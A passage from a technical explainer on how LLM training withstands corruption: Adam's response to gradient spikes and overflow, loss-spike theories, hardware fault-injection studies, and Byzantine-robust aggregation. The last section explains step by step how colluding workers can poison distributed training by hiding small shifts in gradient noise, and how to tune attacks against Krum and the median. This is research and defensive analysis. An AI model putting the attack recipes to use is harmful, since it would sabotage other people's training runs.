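| Movement in the poisoned step, in learning rates | 3.2 | 0.45 |
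| Total movement due to the spike, in learning rates | 32 | 6 |
| Factor by which later updates first shrink | 32 | 224 |
| Steps until the spike's share of $v$ is down to the usual level | 6,900 | 210 |
| Ordinary steps of progress lost in all | 5,600 | 180 |

The last row gives the total shortfall in the weight's movement over all later steps. A smaller $\beta_2$ suppresses the movement more at first, but for so much less time that the total shortfall is about thirty times smaller.

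Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, give a limit on how far Adam can move a weight in any one step. If $\beta_2>\beta_1^2$, the movement is at most

$$\eta\,(1-\beta_1)\sqrt{\frac{\beta_2}{(1-\beta_2)(\beta_2-\beta_1^2)}}$$

which is 7.3 learning rates for $\beta_2=0.999$ and 1.2 for $\beta_2=0.95$. When $\beta_2$ is below $\beta_1^2$ (0.81 for the usual $\beta_1$), the spike fades from the second average faster than from the first. A large remnant in $m$ then meets a small $v$, and the movement can grow with the size of the spike. So reducing $\beta_2$ helps only down to a point.

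Gradients of this size also occur without any fault. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked the first 1,000 steps of language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights and found individual gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size. When they set the outsized gradients to zero in the smallest model, the trained model predicted text better, which suggests that such spikes do harm. They also simulated a single spike in a stream of random gradients. The first average took about 50 steps to recover, and the second was still elevated after more than 200.

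The derivation assumed an unclipped spike, but ordinary clipping gives individual weights only limited protection, because it caps the norm of the whole gradient. In a model with a billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, the typical gradient for one weight is $1/\sqrt{10^9}$, or about 0.00003. A poisoned gradient with the same norm but concentrated on 1,000 weights has a value of about 0.03 for each of them, 1,000 times the typical size, and clipping at a norm of 1 doesn't change it.

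*Adafactor* (2018), which introduced a memory-saving relative of Adam, points out that clipping the gradient limits the size of the step under SGD but may not under adaptive optimisers, because they rescale each weight's gradient after clipping. Adafactor therefore scales down the finished update instead.

Another option is to protect the second average. *Training nGPT* (2026) describes a recipe that clips each weight's gradient so that no single step can raise $v$ by more than a chosen factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and $\beta_2=0.999$. The spike's contribution to $v$ then starts at $v$'s usual level, so the long suppression almost disappears. But the clipped gradient is still about 32 times its usual size, and the weight still moves by about 22 learning rates instead of 32, so this kind of limit mainly protects the steps after the jump.

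### When the numbers overflow

The derivation also assumed that the computer can store $S^2$. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the square of any gradient above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ overflows to infinity. The second average then becomes infinite and stays infinite, because $\beta_2$ times infinity is infinity. As long as $m$ is finite, the update is $m/\infty=0$, and the weight freezes for the rest of the run. (In AdamW, a common variant, weight decay still pulls it slowly towards zero.) When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off clipping, they saw this happen after one corrupted gradient, and training stalled completely. Any checkpoint saved afterwards also contains the infinite value. If the gradient itself is infinite, $m$ becomes infinite too, and the update is $\infty/\infty$, which is NaN.

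Clipping prevents the overflow in $v$, but computing the norm means squaring every gradient, which can also overflow. Squaring a single finite value of $10^{20}$ does so, which makes the norm infinite and the clipping factor zero, just as an infinite gradient would. Because every gradient here is finite, the clipped gradient is zero everywhere, with no NaN. Checking the gradients for infinite values would not catch this, so the code has to check the norm as well.

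When the gradient is zero, Adam keeps moving each weight using old momentum. The averages $m$ and $v$ shrink by factors of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so each weight moves about 90% as far as in the previous step ($0.9/\sqrt{0.999}$), or 92% as far with $\beta_2=0.95$. If the fault recurs at every step, the weight travels a further 9 to 12 times its last movement before it stops. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open whether such updates are dangerous where the loss is steep and the old direction is out of date.

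A long interval of zero gradients can also make later steps too long, because the second average, $v$, keeps shrinking after the weights have stopped moving. With $\beta_2=0.999$, 1,000 such steps reduce $v$ to 37% of its old value, and the first average recovers much faster than $v$ once gradients return. If the gradients return at a steady, normal size, the steps are then up to 1.6 times as long as they should be. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v$ recovers so quickly that the steps are never more than about 10% too long.

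### Loss spikes without an attacker

An out-of-date second average can also make a healthy run unstable. Since Adam divides gradients by $\sqrt{v}$, the curvature that matters for stability is $h/\sqrt{v}$. Momentum raises the limit, and the condition for one weight becomes

$$\frac{\eta h}{\sqrt{v}}<2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$ the right-hand side is 38. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training with Adam settled at this limit instead of staying safely below it.

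Bai and colleagues show how a run crosses the limit on the loss $\theta^2/2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. They used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$.

1. The weight approaches the minimum, and its gradient shrinks.
2. The second average shrinks too, so $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ rises. At step 782 it passes the limit.
3. The weight starts to overshoot and the gradients grow. They are still tiny compared with the old values in $v$, so $v$ keeps falling by about 1% per step and the instability gets worse.
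4. At step 845 the gradients are finally large enough to raise $v$, which shortens the steps.
5. The loss falls again, and the cycle can start over.

When they set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.5, $v$ kept up with the gradients and the loss merely oscillated. They observed seven spikes in a transformer with about 10 million weights, and at each one the curvature along the gradient, rescaled as Adam rescales it, stayed above the limit for at least three consecutive steps. In a language model with 187 million weights, lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent. Their proof is much narrower than these experiments because it covers only a one-dimensional quadratic without momentum, as *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also notes.

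*Adafactor* had already described second averages that lag behind the gradients. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traced loss spikes to this lag in one layer of an image model, where oversized updates appeared one to eight steps before the loss rose. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog, Albert and colleagues examined training runs of models with 7 billion to 546 billion weights. They argue that Adam can enter a state where its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss.

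*COPUS* (2026) studies training software that changes the batch size during a run. The software raises the learning rate when it enlarges the batch, while $v$ still reflects the old gradient scale. The updates are therefore too large for stability for a few steps, and the loss spikes until $v$ adjusts to the new scale.

None of these experiments involved deliberate poisoning, so the following points about poisoned updates are inferences. If a run is close to the stability limit and a bad update displaces the weights in the steepest direction, later honest gradients can enlarge the displacement for dozens of steps, as in the third stage above. The largest bad gradient is not necessarily the most dangerous, because a huge gradient immediately raises $v$, which shortens later steps, while a moderate one can displace the weights and leave $v$ almost unchanged.

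### Where the explanations disagree

The main dispute is whether spikes come from the optimiser or from the shape of the loss. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, argue that regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved, so a successful run eventually reaches a region too sharply curved for its learning rate. Bai and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that one, object that Adam spikes even on a quadratic, where the curvature never changes. Spikes therefore don't require changing curvature, but it may still contribute to them in real networks, and Bai and colleagues concede that both causes probably act together in large runs. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* combines the two by studying how a mismatch between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ affects training on a loss that steepens away from the minimum.

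In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) produced loss spikes in a linear model with a quadratic loss, trained by plain SGD, which keeps no second average. The loss spiked when the learning rate was close to the point of divergence and the inputs were heavy-tailed, which in their model means that the input components followed a steep power law. With a flatter power law, training went from convergence to divergence without spikes. An out-of-date $v$ therefore can't be the only cause of spikes, although they also provoked spikes in a language model by setting $\beta_2$ close to 1. Two of the language model runs read the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights, but they could spike at different steps, so a single bad example is unlikely to be the cause.

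Rounding is another explanation. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adam makes all these scores drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. But the 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 256 and 512 in steps of 2, so small differences between scores that large disappear.

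In small models trained at a very high learning rate, this led to a late rise in the loss from which the runs did not recover. The rise came earliest when the output layer used only 16-bit numbers, and later when it mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. It did not occur in any of the five runs where the output layer used only 32-bit numbers. The result may not carry over to spikes in larger models at normal learning rates.

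The same team also found that, for fast spikes that fade, skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. This is evidence against blaming individual batches. It is weaker evidence against Bai and colleagues' explanation, because a restored second average can go out of date again.

The largest runs show that the state of the model matters as well as the data, though they don't decide between these theories. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of openly published language models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. Late in the first phase of that model's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps of it. When they restarted from step 196,000 instead, the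 run passed the same stretch without a spike, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. If both replays read the same batches, something already in the weights or optimiser state at step 199,500 made the model vulnerable well before the loss jumped.

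## When does a corrupted interval fade, and when does it ruin the run?

In experiments, a small language model recovered almost completely from nine consecutive corrupted steps, and most of the other hardware errors studied did little lasting harm. The runs that ended badly usually had a recurring fault. A few had values that overflowed, or a loss spike shortly before training ended.

### How researchers corrupt a training run

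Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, built like Meta's LLaMA models. Their software intercepted matrix-multiply instructions on the GPU, flipped a chosen bit in one of the inputs and restored the input after the multiplication. The error therefore spread through the calculation much as a real arithmetic fault would. They paired each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed. Without the fault, the two runs would have ended with identical weights.

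In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects, such as a point in a circuit stuck at 0 or 1. They simulated these defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained GPT-2 models of 124 million and 355 million weights on 16 real GPUs and inserted the patterns into the work of one GPU. They completed 7,664 runs, each with a single fault that struck at each step with a fixed probability.

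Other researchers used hardware with real faults. Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference came from the fault. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, 2025) used the same method on 12 faulty machines to find which training settings make faults more harmful.

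Researchers who study real faults don't have to assume what a fault looks like, but they can't choose when or where one occurs. In both studies, each faulty machine also trained the whole model by itself, whereas in a large synchronised run it would be one of many.

### Duration and frequency

The table shows what happened when Altenbernd and colleagues injected one particular fault into the backward pass of their smallest model. The losses are averages over ten random seeds, measured after 1,000 steps. Clean runs varied by about 0.006.

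| Fault | Loss at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| From step 500, for 1 step | 4.30 |
| From step 500, for 3 steps | 4.31 |
| From step 500, for 5 steps | 4.32 |
| From step 500, for 7 steps | 4.33 |
| From step 500, for 9 steps | 4.35 |
| In one step out of 1,000 | 4.30 |
| In one step out of 100 | 4.33 |
| In one step out of ten | 4.77 |
| In every step | 7.38 |

One corrupted step had no measurable effect 500 steps later, and nine in a row raised the loss by 0.05. The same model's clean loss fell from 4.30 at step 1,000 to 3.88 at step 2,000, or about 0.0004 per step. Losses usually fall faster early in training, so the 0.05 increase equals at most about 120 steps of clean training, or 13 for each corrupted step.

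Longer runs lost a similar amount of progress per corrupted step. The team trained all three models for 10,000 steps, with faults that occurred once every 100 steps on average and lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Clean runs had reached those higher values 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. With about 100 faults per run, each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. The average fault lasted three steps, so each corrupted step again set training back 10 to 13 steps.

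This delay is far shorter than the 5,600 steps that a single weight can lose to a thousandfold gradient spike under Adam with the same $\beta_2$ of 0.999, presumably because most weights did not have a spike that large. The delay is still long for random faults, because the researchers had picked the two backward-pass calculations where faults did the most damage.

The spacing between faults matters once they become frequent. Nine corrupted steps in a row did about as much harm as roughly ten scattered over the run, at a rate of one in 100. But raising the rate tenfold, to one step in ten, increased the damage about sixteenfold, from 0.03 to 0.47. Altenbernd and colleagues attribute this to faults arriving before the optimiser has recovered from the previous one.

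Tyagi and colleagues also found that faults in up to 1% of steps left the final model indistinguishable from a clean one, while damage appeared from 5% upwards. A safety mechanism partly explains this. Training in low precision often multiplies the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. When a NaN appears in the loss, the software skips the step and halves the factor. Training carries on after an occasional NaN, but if NaNs come too often, the factor collapses, the software skips many of the steps, and the loss climbs.

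Even a fault that occurs at every step is often harmless. In the 16-bit FP16 format, the median perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of such runs was 28.58, compared with 28.54 for clean training. But one run in twenty ended at 192 or worse, a loss of about 5.3 compared with 3.35 for clean training. These runs converged to a much worse model instead of diverging. An average over many faults is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

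Altenbernd and colleagues measured some harm when they injected faults in one step in 100, while Tyagi and colleagues saw none at that rate. This is probably because Altenbernd and colleagues targeted a sensitive spot on the run's only GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues injected random faults into one of 16 GPUs.

### How large the error is

An error can be large because individual values are badly wrong or because many values are wrong. Xia and colleagues varied the number of corrupted values while training two models, one with about a billion weights and the other with about 600 million, on six GPUs. They injected errors 813 times over 814 steps of training, each time flipping four random bits in either 10 or 100,000 values.

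With 10 corrupted values per injection, the final loss was about 0.02 higher than in clean training. With 100,000, both models diverged to infinite or undefined loss, even though the training code clipped gradients to a norm of 1. When the researchers added an ordinary check for infinite and NaN values, the loss stayed finite and ended 0.12 to 0.13 higher than in clean training. In these runs, overflow determined whether the corruption produced a worse model or an unusable one. Overflow can ruin a run in a single step, as it did in the unclipped run that froze after one corrupted gradient.

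Skipping steps that contain NaNs doesn't always prevent divergence. On one of the faulty machines used by Pei and colleagues, a model with very wide layers had huge gradient spikes, its loss rose slowly, and then NaNs appeared. The researchers repeated the run and skipped every step that contained a NaN, but it diverged after about 1,500 steps. Gradients that were enormous but finite had passed the NaN check.

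The same machine trained a smaller model without any error. A larger model works the chip harder, and Pei and colleagues suggest that this alone could trigger more faults, so the result doesn't necessarily show that larger models are more fragile. For most of the other machines, model size made almost no difference to the final loss.

Large errors in single values can also leave the overall gradient nearly unchanged. Ma and colleagues found a machine on which wrong values in the backward pass differed from the correct ones by a factor of up to about $10^{13}$. A relative error can be this large simply because the correct value is close to zero. In a separate test, the gradient from that machine was never off by more than 1.7% of its length, and the worst of the 15 machines reached 5.1%. These errors are mild compared with the gradient norms of up to $10^{19}$ that Altenbernd and colleagues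 produced by injection.

The number format affects how a damaged run ends. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments on the smaller GPT-2 model, 17% of runs crashed with FP16, 27% with bfloat16 and 42% with the 8-bit format FP8. The share that finished with a noticeably changed perplexity fell from 11% with FP16 to 6% with bfloat16 and 0.5% with FP8.

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its surviving runs end close to the clean result. This label is strange because FP8 also has the most crashes, although a crash is easy to notice. They attribute the pattern to the narrow range of the lower-precision formats. This may explain the FP8 results but not those for bfloat16, which has a much wider range than FP16.

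### Where in the computation it strikes

In the backward pass, each layer computes two kinds of gradient. The gradient for its weights goes into the average and then to the optimiser. The gradient for its inputs goes to the previous layer, which uses it to compute its own gradients.

The studies disagree about which calculations are most sensitive. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults raised the final loss almost only when they occurred in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults did the least damage in the gradients for the weights. In their tests, faults in the forward pass or in the gradients for the inputs did far more damage and crashed up to about 60% of runs.

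Tyagi and colleagues explain the difference partly by averaging, which divides an error in one GPU's weight gradients by 16. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in data-parallel training an error in the forward pass or in the input gradients also reaches the other GPUs only through the averaged weight gradients, so averaging divides its effect by 16 too.

How far the error spreads before averaging may be a better explanation. An error in a weight gradient stays in one part of one layer, while an error in an input gradient passes through all the earlier layers and can corrupt the weight gradients in each. This would also fit the results of Altenbernd and colleagues, whose backward-pass faults included both kinds. But it doesn't explain why they found the forward pass so robust, and their study differs from the other in too many ways (fault patterns, number of GPUs, training software)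 to isolate the cause.

Xia and colleagues compared individual parts of the forward pass. In a transformer, each token has three vectors called its query, key and value. Attention compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. An MLP block then processes each token separately.

If a fault makes an attention value or an MLP output far too large, the error passes directly to later layers and the loss jumps. A fault in a query or key changes only the weights used to average the values. The result is still an average of ordinary values, so nothing looks extreme, but it contains information from the wrong tokens.

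This fits the pattern described earlier, in which errors in queries and keys left the largest final gaps, while errors elsewhere, here in values and MLP outputs, caused peaks that mostly faded. Xia and colleagues suggest that the altered attention keeps influencing later updates, but they did not test why clean steps fail to correct it.

The pattern held when the researchers moved the fault to a different layer, when they changed the number of corrupted values, and when they reduced the share of faulty steps from 1% to 0.1%. At 0.1%, a run of about 800 steps has roughly one faulty step, so a single faulty step can have an effect that several hundred steps of further training don't remove. The effect may be tiny, though, because the researchers counted any difference larger than those between clean runs, which were below 0.0005.

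The parts of the model differed much less in the backward pass, where errors in most of the tested gradients caused similarly large deviations.

### Weights that drift while the loss looks normal

When Ma and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on their faulty machines, the loss curves were nearly identical to those from healthy hardware, but the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run. They drifted at a similar rate on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. One machine matched the healthy run exactly for 450 steps and then drifted away quickly.

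Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault only triggers the separation, which training then amplifies. If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of harm. They tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on a reading-comprehension task, CosmosQA. Most models trained on faulty machines either matched the healthy one exactly or answered about 5% or 6% of the questions differently. A model trained on a healthy machine with the data in a different order differed on 6.7%. Accuracy was also about the same.

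Tyagi and colleagues worry more about the same kind of drift. Some of their GPT-2 models had normal perplexity but scored lower than clean models on two language tests. Those drops are hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary between clean runs of such a small model.

### Early, late and unstable phases of training

Faults that began at step 2,571 did more damage in the GPT-2 experiments than faults that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. Tyagi and colleagues take this to mean that a model is more sensitive early in training. But the faults stayed active until the end of the run, so the earlier ones also had more steps to do damage.

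Pei and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a model on the faulty machines both from the beginning and from a checkpoint that a healthy machine had saved at step 2,000. By then the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, was over. The last column of the table shows how many machines had a final loss more than 0.5% above the healthy run's.

| Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Trained on faulty machines | Worst final loss, relative to healthy | Machines clearly worse, out of 12 |
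|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | from the start | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | from the start | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | from the start | one run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | from the start | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | from the start | +3.08% | 6 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | from step 2,000 | +0.05% | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.99 | from step 3,000 | +1.21% | 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the faults did serious damage if they were present from the start and almost none if they began after the warm-up. Exposure time can hardly explain this, since the runs with faults from the start spent 5,000 steps on the faulty machines and the others spent 4,000. The one run that diverged did so after a loss spike at around step 2,000, shortly after the warm-up ended. Early faults may therefore have made that run fragile without ruining it immediately.

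The table also shows that the same hardware faults became more harmful as the learning rate or $\beta_2$ rose. Raising either makes training less stable even on healthy machines, for the optimiser-related reasons described earlier. However, the healthy run in the last row was smooth throughout those steps, and five machines still ended clearly worse. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a run could tolerate a fault.

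Training diverged even though Pei and colleagues clipped all gradients to a norm of 1. It did not diverge when they also limited each weight's gradient to a suitable multiple of its usual size, which suggests that outsized gradients for individual weights caused the divergence.

A much smaller fault can ruin the run near the end of training, because the model has no time to recover. In the CosmosQA experiment, fine-tuning on healthy hardware raised accuracy from 56% to 91%. On several faulty machines, the loss spiked in the middle of the run but came down again, and the final accuracy was normal. On another, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong.

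An accuracy of zero looks like training collapse, but the runs with earlier spikes suggest that the model might have recovered if training had continued. The same machine produced normal models on two other question-answering tasks, so the outcome also depended on chance or on the task.

### How often real faults occur

In 2023, the Gemini team estimated that a silent data corruption event would occur every week or two. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs in 2024. That is one every nine days.

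More recently, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, used a detector named AEGIS to monitor ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident every eight days.

The agreement with the older figures is partly a coincidence, because the companies counted different things. Meta's six cases all interrupted the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss, a rate that would be one every seven weeks on 10,000 GPUs. The true number of silent cases is probably higher than Lei and colleagues found, since their system checked only a sample of some calculations and they later found another faulty GPU by other means.

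All 18 incidents recurred on the same GPUs, at intervals of seconds to days. None was the most reassuring case, a single corrupted interval on otherwise healthy hardware. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a second study from ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each of 23 defective GPUs. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, others only once in about 100 million replays.

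Testing new hardware catches only some of these faults. About a quarter appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after around a year of use. According to Zheng and colleagues, a GPU's error rate usually rises once it has begun to fail.

The outcome also depends heavily on chance. In one case they describe, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, which contained a defective GPU. At least six had loss spikes, at different steps, while others had none.

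The injection experiments used far higher fault rates than one incident every eight days. If a training step takes ten seconds, that is one incident in about 69,000 steps, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault every 100 steps. They found that each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps, so an incident would undo about 0.05% of the progress made in eight days. This is only a rough estimate, because an incident can include many corrupted steps, and the setback per fault was measured on models of at most 1.3 billion weights on one GPU. It does suggest that the average fault does little harm, and that the risk lies in the rare fault that ends a run.

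### When one interval is enough

In these experiments, no short interval of random, finite errors ruined a pretraining run while clipping was on and plenty of steps remained. The table lists changes to these conditions that could let a single interval do lasting damage.

| What has to come together | Interval needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An infinite or NaN value reaches the weights or the optimiser state, and no clipping or check stops it | one step | Altenbernd and colleagues saw it freeze a run |
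| A large error strikes shortly before training ends | probably short | one fine-tuning run by Ma and colleagues |
| A large finite error strikes while a high learning rate or $\beta_2$ keeps the run close to instability | unknown, possibly one step | calculations, and a divergence reported by Pei and colleagues with a fault that stayed active |
| Faults strike so often that the model cannot recover in between | hundreds of steps or more | injections by Altenbernd and colleagues and by Tyagi and colleagues |
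| An attacker chooses the error | one step under plain SGD without clipping, otherwise unknown | the proof by Blanchard and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for overflow, because the result follows necessarily from the arithmetic and the experiment confirmed it. Overflow is also the easiest condition to prevent. A team may be able to recover from a spike near the end of the run if it still has a checkpoint from before the spike.

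The third row matters most for large runs, since developers often choose high learning rates to train faster. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, training on a faulty machine diverged at the learning rate that gave the best final loss on healthy hardware. It is impossible to tell whether that divergence took hundreds of faults or a single unlucky one, because the machine could produce errors throughout the run.

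The nine-step result doesn't show how long a deliberate attack can last without ruining the run. As the warm-up ends, a malicious worker could push the same weights in the same direction at every step, which independent bit flips would almost never do.

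## Can corruption too small to stand out still stop convergence?

Yes, in experiments with small image classifiers, colluding minorities of workers stopped training from converging by sending contributions of ordinary size. Robust aggregation rules sometimes made the damage worse, because they limit how far the combined update can be from the honest contributions but don't ensure that it points in a direction that improves the model.

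### When an update lowers the loss

Write $g$ for the true gradient at the current weights, which the workers would find with unlimited clean data, and $F$ for the combined update. If the curvature along the step is at most $h$, a step with learning rate $\gamma$ gives

$$L(\theta-\gamma F)\le L(\theta)-\gamma\langle g,F\rangle+\frac{h\gamma^2}{2}\lVert F\rVert^2$$

The inner product $\langle g,F\rangle$ is the sum of the two vectors' weight-by-weight products. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. For a small enough learning rate the last term hardly matters, so the loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Since $F$ is noisy, the inner product has to be positive on average, though not at every step. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) proposed judging robust rules by this descent condition.

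A limit on distance guarantees the condition only while the gradient is long. If a rule keeps $F$ within a distance $r$ of $g$, then

$$\langle g,F\rangle\ge\lVert g\rVert\,(\lVert g\rVert-r)$$

which is certain to be positive only if $r$ is smaller than $\lVert g\rVert$. For the robust rules, $r$ depends on how much the honest workers disagree. With one bad worker out of ten, the smallest possible coefficient is 0.125, so even the best rule can be off by $\sqrt{0.125}$, or 35%, of the typical disagreement. Once the honest gradients scatter by more than about 2.8 times the length of their average, that error can be longer than the average itself. Late in training this becomes more likely, because the gradient shrinks and the noise doesn't. (The proof for Krum does cover the direction of the update, but its condition on the noise eventually fails for the same reason.)

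### Hiding in the noise

Take a single weight for which the honest workers' gradients have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Out of fifty workers, 38 are honest and twelve collude. Each colluder sends −0.9, one standard deviation below the honest mean. The average is then typically

$$\frac{38\times0.1+12\times(-0.9)}{50}=-0.14$$

so the weight moves the wrong way. Nothing about −0.9 looks suspicious, since about six of the 38 honest workers will have sent something lower. The average isn't suspicious either. With fifty honest workers it would fall below −0.14 by chance in about one step out of 22. But chance errors cancel over many steps, and the colluders' errors don't.

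*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack based on this idea. The colluding workers pool their honest results, estimate the mean and standard deviation for every weight, and all send the mean plus $z$ standard deviations. The attackers don't need to know which direction is harmful, because they push every weight in the same direction at every step.

The colluders choose $z$, the number of standard deviations they move from the honest mean, to be as large as possible while leaving enough honest workers further out for the malicious value to be the median. With 24 colluders out of 50 workers, only two honest workers have to lie further out, so $z$ can be 1.75 and the median ends up at or near 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean. With 12 colluders out of 51, the same formula allows only about 0.6. The paper's experiments used a larger $z$, 1 or 1.5,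 because a malicious value can distort a robust rule's result without being the median.

The table shows several rules applied to the example with fifty workers, assuming bell-shaped noise. The last column shows how Baruch and colleagues' attack affected a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when a fifth of the workers colluded with $z=1$. They reported relative drops in accuracy, which are converted here using the clean accuracy of 59.6%.

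| Rule | Result for the weight (honest mean 0.1) | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.14 | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | −0.30 | 33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.31 | not tested |
| Bulyan | not calculated | 29% |
| Krum | −0.90 | 20% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average, which dilutes the colluders' shift with 38 honest values. The trimmed mean removes extreme values on both sides, but the colluders' values are not extreme, so it removes some of the highest honest values and keeps some of the colluders' values.

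Krum does worst because the colluders send identical vectors. Suppose the gradients have many weights that all behave like the one in the example. The squared distance from an honest gradient to any other gradient, honest or colluding, is then about 2 per weight. Krum picks the gradient with the lowest total squared distance to its 36 nearest neighbours, and for an honest gradient that total is 72 per weight. Because a colluder has eleven exact copies at distance zero, its total is 50, and Krum uses its vector as the entire update.

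According to the summary of the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, colluding workers cut accuracy by 50% on three image datasets while making up less than 25% of the total. With Krum as the aggregation rule, corrupting 5% of the workers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a third.

Plain averaging is still a poor defence, because a single huge contribution defeats it. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule is in use could have one worker send huge values while the others send corruptions small enough to pass as normal variation between workers.

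A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, asked whether the result was a tautology, since defences fail when their assumptions don't hold. The result doesn't contradict the proofs, because the noise in the example is far above the level that Krum's proof allows. But the noise in ordinary training exceeds that level too, so the proofs offer little protection late in a run. The meta-reviewer called the attack a useful contribution but asked for a clearer account of the setting, because some of the defeated rules may still be robust in the one they were designed for.

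### Small gradients in reverse

Xie and colleagues directly attack the inner product between the true gradient and the aggregated gradient. Every Byzantine worker sends $-\varepsilon$ times the average of the honest gradients, where $\varepsilon$ sets the length of the malicious update. The most effective length depends on the aggregation rule.

Against a plain average, the reversed gradients have to outweigh the honest ones. With 14 honest and 11 bad workers the average is

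$$\frac{14-11\,\varepsilon}{25}\,g$$

which points the wrong way only if $\varepsilon$ is above $14/11$, or about 1.27. A shorter reversed gradient slows training down but doesn't turn it around.

Krum can fall for a much shorter one. For 25 workers and 11 attackers, it adds up the distances to the 12 nearest neighbours. Each attacker has ten identical copies, so only two of its distances count. Suppose noise puts every honest gradient at a distance $s$ from $g$, in unrelated directions. An attacker's score is then about $2\,(s^2+(1+\varepsilon)^2\lVert g\rVert^2)$. An honest gradient's score is at most about $24\,s^2$, and it reaches that value when the attackers are too far away to be among its neighbours. The attacker therefore wins as long as

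$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\lVert g\rVert<\sqrt{11}\,s\approx3.3\,s$$

If the noise has the same norm as the gradient, any $\varepsilon$ up to about 2.3 gets through. A very short reversed gradient is the safest choice for the attacker because it lies near the centre of the scattered honest gradients.

To test this, Xie and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and repeated each experiment ten times. After a period of normal training, they replaced the gradients of 11 randomly chosen workers in every step. The table compares the outcome for Krum with the calculated effect on a plain average.

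| Length $\varepsilon$ of the reversed gradient | Krum, measured | Plain average, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fails | 52% of a normal step |
| 0.5 | fails | 34% of a normal step |
| 1 | fails | 12% of a normal step |
| 10 | withstands the attack | 3.8 normal steps backwards |

Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against reversed gradients, and Krum withstood them. Xie and colleagues explain that those gradients were very large in magnitude, the one case in which Krum easily rejects them.

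The median has a different weakness. If 12 of 25 workers are bad and all send values on the same side of the honest ones, the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. For example, if three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two bad ones send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. With 13 honest workers and bell-shaped noise, the lowest honest value is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the median has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is smaller than that.

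In the experiment with 12 bad workers, the median failed at both positive lengths tested, 0.1 and 10. It also stopped making progress when the bad workers sent zeros. Each of the two rules was tested with the highest share of bad workers it is supposed to tolerate, so the results show that the rules can fail within their stated limits, but not how they cope with a few bad workers.

### One bad weight among many

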